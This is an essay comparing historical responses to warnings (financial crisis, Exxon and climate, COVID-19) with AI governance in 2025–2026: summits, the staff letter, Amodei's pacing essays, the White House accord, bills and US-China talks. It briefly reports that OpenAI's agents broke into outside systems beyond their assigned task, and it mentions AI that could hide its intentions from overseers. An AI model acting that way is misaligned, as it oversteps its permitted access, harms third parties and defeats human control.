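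Sinick based his impressions on one book by the economist Alan Blinder, and MIRI admitted that the comparison with AI was imperfect. The crisis was not a matter of life and death for the people who could have prevented it, and preventing it would have required national rather than global cooperation. Governments also acted quickly once the crisis began. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, and in 2010, twelve years after Born's warning, it passed a law that brought most derivatives under supervision. Governments would have no time to learn in this way from a catastrophe that ended human control of AI.

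### What Exxon's scientists predicted

Exxon's scientists understood the danger of their company's product much better than the securitisation managers understood the danger of theirs. They warned executives of potentially catastrophic global warming from at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) measured how accurate the scientists' forecasts were.

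A search of 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific publications found 16 temperature projections from between 1977 and 2003. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of them with models they built or ran themselves, often with outside researchers. Depending on the measure, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, meaning that their difference from the warming that followed was within the margin of error. On average, they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent scientists did. Exxon's scientists also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000.

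Supran and colleagues found that the company's public statements, which emphasised uncertainty and disparaged climate models, contradicted its own data. Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but other scientists can check the projections against the temperature record. An accurate internal forecast shows that people in the company could have known about the warming, although it does not prove that every executive believed it.

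Exxon therefore failed to act because it lacked the incentive. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, but Exxon earned most of its money from oil and gas and had nothing comparable to sell instead. Frontier AI developers have been far more open about the danger than Exxon was, but their incentives are closer to Exxon's than to DuPont's because advanced AI is their main business.

### Climate policy since 1990

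The United Nations' climate panel published its first report in 1990, and by 2001 there was a strong scientific consensus that people were warming the planet. Governments signed a first climate treaty in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. It took until the Paris Agreement of 2015 for nearly every country to promise to act, and each chose its own target.

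Fossil fuels and cement released about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990. They will release about 38.2 billion in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). That is 0.4 percent less than in 2025, partly because of an oil shock caused by conflict in Iran. Emissions from deforestation and other changes in land use are rising, so total carbon dioxide emissions will still increase, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. At this rate the world will use up its remaining allowance for 1.5°C of warming, the more ambitious of the two Paris goals, in less than four years.

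The UN Environment Programme concluded in October 2026 that the world could no longer avoid significantly overshooting 1.5°C of warming. Emissions would have to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot as small as possible, but countries' latest pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

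The United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. President Trump has called climate change a hoax and reversed clean energy policies. American greenhouse gas emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The Global Carbon Project expects American carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 1.3 percent in 2026, mainly because the country is burning less coal. Sinick expected scientific concern to reach and influence political leaders. Scientists' concern about climate change did reach American presidents, but voters later elected one who rejected it.

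Climate policy has not failed completely. In 2015 the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming, and the outlook has since improved by at least a few tenths of a degree. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3 percent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before. According to the UN summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheap substitutes made it easier to limit emissions, as they had with CFCs, but they arrived decades later.

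### Whether climate change is a fair comparison

MIRI thought climate policy was a poor guide to how leaders will treat AI, partly because warming mainly harms poor people in poor countries, which gives policy-makers less personal reason to prevent it. MIRI also thought the expected damage from warming was very small compared with that from AI. It thought warming would, in the median case, cost the poorest people about 20 percent of their income a year, while scientists considered human extinction from warming very unlikely.

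The first part of this argument is partly right. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres presented the 2026 findings, he said that the people least responsible were suffering "first and worst". But the head of the UN Environment Programme added that every country was feeling the effects, including the United States. Most of the leaders who made climate policy in 1990 will have died before the worst damage arrives, so they had even less personal motive to prevent it.

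But the poverty of the victims explains less than the number of countries involved. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage worldwide. Suppose that this damage fell equally on everyone on Earth. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so its share would be

4% × $190 ≈ $8 per tonne.

A selfish American government would then refuse to spend $50 to avoid emitting a tonne, even though the world would gain $140. Every other country would face a similar temptation. Climate policy would have a serious collective action problem even if the rich had as much to fear as the poor.

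A president who expected AI to kill everyone would have a strong selfish reason to prevent it, so MIRI is right that the failure of climate policy does not show how leaders would respond to a threat to their own lives. But developers in an AI race are in the same position as the companies and countries that failed to act on climate change, because they would bear the burden of restraint themselves and share the benefit with everyone. Governments also had decades to negotiate over climate change, which makes their slowness more worrying for a danger that could arrive within a few years.

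### Warnings of a pandemic

COVID-19 is a better test of MIRI's argument because a virus can infect anyone, so leaders had personal reasons to fear a pandemic. Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, spent three nights in intensive care in April 2020, and Trump went to hospital with the disease that October. Leaders had also heard many warnings. SARS had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. In 2005 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza, and Bill Gates told a large audience in 2015 that the world was not ready for the next epidemic.

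The warnings became very specific in 2019. American health officials ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. In September the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank had set up, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

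The following month the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their preparedness. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second. The average score was about 40, and the researchers stressed that no country was fully prepared.

By May 2023 COVID-19 had killed more than 1.1 million Americans, one of the highest death rates of any rich country. The government's first test kits were faulty, and its rules at first stopped other laboratories from using their own. It had not properly restocked its reserve of masks after the 2009 influenza pandemic. When President Trump played down the virus, at least, he had already received the warning and believed it. He told the journalist Bob Woodward on 7 February 2020 that the virus was deadlier than even severe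 influenza, and in March that he liked to play it down because he did not want to create a panic.

Researchers disagree about how badly the ranking failed. A large international team found in *The Lancet* in 2022 that such scores did not predict which of 177 countries had fewer infections or deaths. People's trust in their government and in each other was more closely related to low infection rates. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, reported in 2023 that higher scores did go with fewer deaths after adjusting for age and uncounted deaths, though the United States remained an exception. The index measured a country's capacity to respond to an emergency, which did not guarantee that its leaders would use it.

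South Korea handled COVID-19 much better after learning from a small disaster. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people there, and the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly. It authorised its first COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after its first case. By the end of 2021 about 5,600 South Koreans had died of COVID-19, and the American death rate was more than twenty times as high. This supports the hope that a minor AI accident could prompt useful preparation, at least in the country where it happened. Governments in most other countries knew about SARS and MERS but did not prepare nearly as well.

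### The vaccines

Vaccines are the best evidence from the pandemic that elites can respond well. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine less than eleven months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. The American government spent roughly $18 billion on its vaccine programme in 2020. It ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work, so companies could build factories during the trials. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination prevented 14 to 20 million deaths worldwide in its first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated that it prevented about 2.5 million up to 2024, which would still be a great success.

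Developing COVID-19 vaccines avoided most of the obstacles that had blocked preparation for a pandemic. Companies expected to profit from a vaccine, and each government could protect its own citizens without waiting for others. Scientists had spent years studying related viruses and the messenger RNA technology behind the first vaccines, and trials with tens of thousands of volunteers could establish within months whether a vaccine worked. Sharing the doses required more cooperation and went badly. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose by the end of 2021.

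Governments might fund AI safety research as urgently as they funded COVID-19 vaccines if they became frightened enough. But researchers would need a reliable way to tell whether a safety method would work on AI more capable than any they had tested, and nobody has one. They would also have to finish before such AI arrived, whereas vaccine developers could still save millions of people after the pandemic had begun.

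### Preparedness after COVID-19

The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year on preparing for pandemics, including about $10.5 billion in new international funding. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by 2024. If such a pandemic happens once a century, the average loss is $138 billion a year. The new funding would pay for itself if it prevented about 8 percent of that loss, even without counting the lives saved.

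Governments created a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. Its first two rounds of grants totaled about $885 million, less than a tenth of the new funding that the WHO and the World Bank thought necessary for a single year. Also in 2022, President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future biological threats, but Congress did not provide it. The main federal grants for emergency preparedness in American states and cities fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. By 2024 they had risen 9 percent, to $735 million, while prices had risen about 21 percent.

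The United States has since reversed some of its progress. In 2025 its health department cancelled a contract for a bird flu vaccine and wound down 22 projects based on messenger RNA, the technology behind its greatest success in the pandemic. The country left the WHO in January 2026. These decisions fit the finding that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparation, though Trump and his health secretary also had their own objections to the WHO and the vaccines.

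WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. It commits countries to better surveillance and to sharing vaccines and drugs more fairly. But they left the hardest question, how countries that share samples of dangerous viruses would receive a share of the resulting products, to an annex with a target date of May 2026. Countries can sign the agreement only after they have adopted the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. The agreement leaves each government free to decide on its own lockdowns, travel bans and vaccination rules.

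With COVID-19, weak incentives and poor coordination were bigger problems than disbelief. Few governments doubted before 2020 that another pandemic would come, but preparing for one brought politicians little reward, and countries competed for masks and vaccines when it arrived. The pandemic made the danger impossible to overlook, but it did not change politicians' incentives for long.

### The seven cases compared

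| Case | Early warning | Elites personally exposed | Cost of restraint or prevention | Number of actors | Time from warning to action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945, Franck Report | Yes | Very high | Two at first, nine armed states now | 18 years to the first test ban | No use in war since 1945, several close calls |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, biologists' vote | Yes, laboratory scientists first | Low | One small scientific field | About 1 year | No known disaster, and the danger proved small |
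| Ozone layer | 1974, Molina and Rowland | Somewhat | Low to moderate | A few large producers, most countries | 13 years to a treaty | Slow recovery |
| Asteroids | 1980, Alvarez and colleagues | Yes, but the chance is tiny | Very low | Mainly one agency | 18 years to NASA's search goal | Most large asteroids found, most smaller ones not |
| Financial crisis | 1998, Born | Money and reputation | Moderate | Dozens of large firms, several regulators | 12 years, after the crash | Severe global recession |
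| Climate change | 1977 inside Exxon, 1990 worldwide | Little | High | Almost every country | 25 years from 1990 to the Paris Agreement | Warming heading for 2.8°C |
| COVID-19 | 2005, Bush's request | Yes | Low before the outbreak, very high after | Almost every country | Some action at once, too little after 15 years | About 15 million extra deaths by the end of 2021, very fast vaccines |

*The entries on exposure and cost are rough judgements.*

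Leaders have not consistently handled threats better when they were personally at risk. They had a great deal to fear from nuclear war and pandemics, yet they took serious risks with nuclear weapons and prepared badly for a pandemic. Ozone depletion threatened most of them less directly, and they dealt with it fairly well. This counts against relying only on leaders' desire to survive, which was one of Sinick's main reasons for optimism.

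Cost fits the outcomes better. Recombinant DNA, the ozone layer and asteroids are the clearest successes, and restraint or prevention was fairly cheap in all three. But preparing for a pandemic was cheap too, so a low cost is not enough. The pattern could also be luck. If four of the seven cases were cheap and cost made no difference, all three successes would still fall among the cheap cases about 11 percent of the time:

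4 ÷ 35 ≈ 11%,

where 35 is the number of ways to choose three cases out of seven, and 4 is the number of ways to choose all three from the cheap ones. A reader who searches several columns for a pattern is likelier still to find one by accident.

The dates depend heavily on what counts as a warning and what counts as action. Governments signed their first climate treaty two years after the 1990 report, so one could enter 2 years for climate change instead of 25. All seven cases began with a warning that somebody remembered, so the table cannot show how often disasters arrive unannounced or how often warnings prove false. It also contains no case of human extinction and no danger that might deceive the people trying to contain it, as a sufficiently capable AI could.

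## What governments and AI companies have done so far

AI is an eighth, unfinished case. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies and many politicians knew of the danger, so their actions directly test whether awareness leads to action. A president who signs a statement gives up nothing, and a company that breaks a voluntary promise usually faces no penalty. A law can force a company to act, but most laws on AI risk so far set what companies must disclose and leave them free to make AI more capable as fast as they can.

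### Summits, promises and laws before 2026

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States set up institutes to test new models, and several other governments later did the same. The institutes depended on companies for access and could not block a release.

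At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, set their own risk limits, and hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. Most of the leading American companies published a framework. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework, which it could do without penalty, and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate. It pointed to rivals that were pressing ahead.

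Appeals from outside the companies achieved less. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that companies did not adopt the six-month pause that Bengio and others requested in an open letter in March 2023. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that letter, published a stronger demand, whose signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

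California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, and each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

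Meanwhile, national governments were losing interest in safety. At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance spoke about opportunity, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, though both organizations continued to test models.

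In December 2025 President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*, the order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny broadband money to states that had them. An order cannot cancel a state law, and states kept passing them. New York's governor signed a safety law later that month. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that by June 2026 Illinois had passed one that requires auditors to check whether a company follows its own framework.

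### Early access and a forced withdrawal

In June 2026, Trump issued an executive order creating a form of federal oversight in which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The publication Transformer describes the order as a victory for the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director over David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who had tried to stop it. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, thought the order was a mistake because it prepared the way for a licensing system whose details were secret. Dave Kasten, another policy specialist, called the review period a reasonable compromise but worried more about models that companies use only internally. He pointed out that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew about it.

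The government soon went beyond voluntary access. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

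An American administration kept two frontier models off the market for nineteen days without any new law from Congress. This is the clearest case so far of a government overruling a frontier developer. Withdrawing a model restricts who can use it, but does not by itself stop the developer from training a better one.

### The staff letter

In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

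In *Import AI 467*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprints a letter he signed. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they wanted the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people control the speed of automated AI research.

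The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to slow AI down later. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Anthropic had asked for a similar option in June. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying it expected that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to control the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints OpenAI's statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

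The letter is strong evidence about incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Miller, an outsider, had predicted this situation, and people inside the companies were now saying they were in it.

In a letter in early September, the legislators behind three state safety laws urged all frontier developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

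### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei went from asking for the option to slow down to asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but added that progress would still seem fast. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked systems outside their assigned task.

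He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

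Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei also set the condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he wanted tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed the same day that AI development needed to slow down, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) in the *New York Times*. Altman said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step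 Plan*.

Some critics suspected Anthropic of self-interest, arguing that the proposed rules would protect its lead and hold back smaller competitors (TheWrap, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits if everyone slows down while it is ahead, so its support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of public spirit but may be more likely to last.

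Amodei's second step needed the government's cooperation, which President Trump refused. Speaking in Ireland the next day, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Within two days he had called the issue a "hoax" and written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) adds that Johnson and Trump were nevertheless summoning AI leaders to the White House.

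### The White House accord of 29 September

The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. An Associated Press report carried by CityNews named Altman for OpenAI, but most reports name Brockman.

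The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
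2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord carries no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common auditor or agreed method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense one day.

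Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote in Townhall that each developer had agreed to embed outside evaluators in its laboratories, but the developers promised less in the accord. An auditor can carry out assessments without the permanent, employee-like access that Amodei proposed. The accord also lacks any limit on the rate of progress, which Amodei wrote his essay to argue for.

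Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products the same day. During Altman's presentation, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, people at OpenAI had already noticed the danger, so an auditor would help only if executives had to act on the findings.

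### Congress after the November election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

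The bill most likely to pass is probably the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in June. It would require developers to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing the safety of their models. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". No other measure with much support in both parties would let an official stop development. But the secretary could use this power only once the danger was visible and imminent, so it would not help against an AI that hid its intentions until it could no longer be stopped.

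The bill would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates considered this an acceptable concession in exchange for national rules, while others thought it would leave the regulation of AI development to Congress, which had never passed such rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits of AI systems that help to build new ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

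Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, outlawing superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency could protect the public. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secure systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Existing AI already speeds up AI research and has entered secure systems without permission, so which models the ban covered would depend on how many of the criteria a model had to meet.

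Other legislators have narrower plans. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want developers to maintain a "kill switch" that the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a switch that the companies would control. He said that any broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably until the new Congress met (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

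Trump could also veto any bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they may need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. More than two dozen members from both parties joined a new House caucus on AI safety in November, so there is some Republican support, but it is far from certain to be enough.

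Democrats also disagree among themselves. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their work. CityNews reported that in early December legislators had not agreed on which ideas to put in a final bill. But Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier.

### Talks with China and delays in Europe

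The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risk but have not agreed to slow development. Just before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He and Xi still agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to a White House announcement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

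The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the next round, in Shenzhen in November, would include sharing methods for testing AI. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders there that he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. The next day he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

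*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not start major military operations alone. This extends a November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is still a statement of principle, and it covers armies rather than the companies that train frontier models.

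The testing methods and the incident channel may matter more in the long run. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals can hold back more safely if each can quickly see that the other has stopped. A channel for reporting accidents does not show whether a rival has stopped, but shared tests could be a first step towards inspections that would, if both governments ever wanted them.

The United States has stricter rules on selling advanced chips, which limit how fast a rival can develop AI, but it has applied them inconsistently. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the best chip it could previously sell there. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. But on 16 November it restricted Chinese companies' use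 of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

The European Union has the most extensive binding law, the AI Act of 2024, but has postponed part of it. Duties for high-risk systems, which include software that companies use to screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*. The delay is stronger evidence of Europe's appetite for regulation than of its attitude to extinction risk, because separate duties have required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025.

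| Measure | Date | Kind | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration | November 2023 | Statement | Several countries set up testing institutes |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary promise | Most leading American companies published frameworks |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding rule | Companies must disclose plans and incidents |
| Order on early access | June 2026 | Voluntary promise | OpenAI agreed to take part |
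| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Binding rule | In effect for 19 days |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | Statement | No tools for slowing AI yet |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary promise | No penalties or common auditor |
| FRONTIER Act and superintelligence ban | June and September 2026 | Binding rules, if passed | Neither has passed |
| US–China "joint guardrails" | November 2026 | Statement | A principle on military use |
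| EU duties for high-risk systems | Due August 2026 | Binding rule | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### Whether any company slowed down

None of these measures requires a company to improve AI more slowly, so any slowdown has to be voluntary. Release dates show little sign of a slowdown. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October, 13 days after Zuckerberg signed the accord. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 58 days after Amodei's essay. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November.

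Epoch combines many tests of AI into a single scale. Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gain of five points would normally take

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months.

After the staff letter appeared, Clark described Astra as OpenAI's next major model, so the company had not yet released it when the letter came out. The five-point gain therefore took less than three and a half months. One step on such a scale is a rough measure, but it is not evidence that progress slowed after the summer.

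However, companies spend months training and testing a model, so the October and November releases mostly reflect decisions made before Amodei's essay. A company that slowed its research in September might not release a noticeably weaker model until 2027. Fable 5.2 might also have been better or come out earlier without the extra caution, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check.

Companies have withheld some models. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected organisations because it was good at hacking, and OpenAI used an unreleased model for the mathematical proofs it published in October. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals but does much less about Amodei's first concern, because a company can still use the model internally to build a better one. Musk's suggestion that companies withhold capabilities while research continues has the same weakness.

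How companies use their computing power might be a better sign. In Townhall, Thayer cites an estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of it to run AI for users, and he assumes that most of the rest goes towards more capable systems. He wants them to commit at least 75 percent to users. Zuckerberg has pledged that Meta will devote most of its computing power to serving people. Such commitments would slow research only if total computing power did not grow. If a company halved research's share while its total tripled, research would still receive 50 percent more than before.

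Altman may have made the most costly gesture when he postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay did not leave it short of money for development.

In November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for legislation and listed voluntary actions Anthropic had taken. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company. But he objects that it is still racing towards superintelligence to set an example of responsible behaviour, which encourages rivals to race too. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate.

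### The administration's reasons

Trump and his officials have given serious reasons for refusing to slow AI down, mainly competition with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump's estimate that the United States leads by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and his promise not to slow down. Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because the best defence against cyberattacks by Chinese models is a better American model.

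Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that safety rules would affect the race too little to matter, and might even help. This argument is strong for audits and incident reports, which cost little compared with training a model, but weaker for a deliberate slowdown. By Trump's estimate, the United States could slow down by three months and still lead by nine to fifteen months. But Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, which would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or lost access to chips. The administration's decision to allow H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with its fear of losing the race.

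China's government has been no more enthusiastic about a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation is partly true, since Amodei did want to limit China's access to chips. That condition makes the plan easier for Americans to accept but harder for China to join.

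The second reason is economic. Trump told a reporter after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable rules, "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Critics answer that the AI companies themselves describe a danger that would destroy far more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared building superintelligence on these terms to Russian roulette. Trump does not accept that the danger is real. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he likened fears of extinction to warnings about climate change, which he also considers a hoax. If he is right about the danger, his policy is sensible, so he and his critics disagree about whether the danger is real rather than about incentives.

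Officials also distrust regulators. Thayer argues that the accord achieved in weeks what agencies would have needed years to do, and Trump says the government already has great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June supports Trump's claim. Johnson says companies can slow down if they want to, but he ignores their employees' reason for writing to the government, which was that each company would lose by slowing down alone. Competition law may also be an obstacle for the companies, and Thayer hoped the accord would end their request for an exemption.

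### A fast reaction or a set of promises

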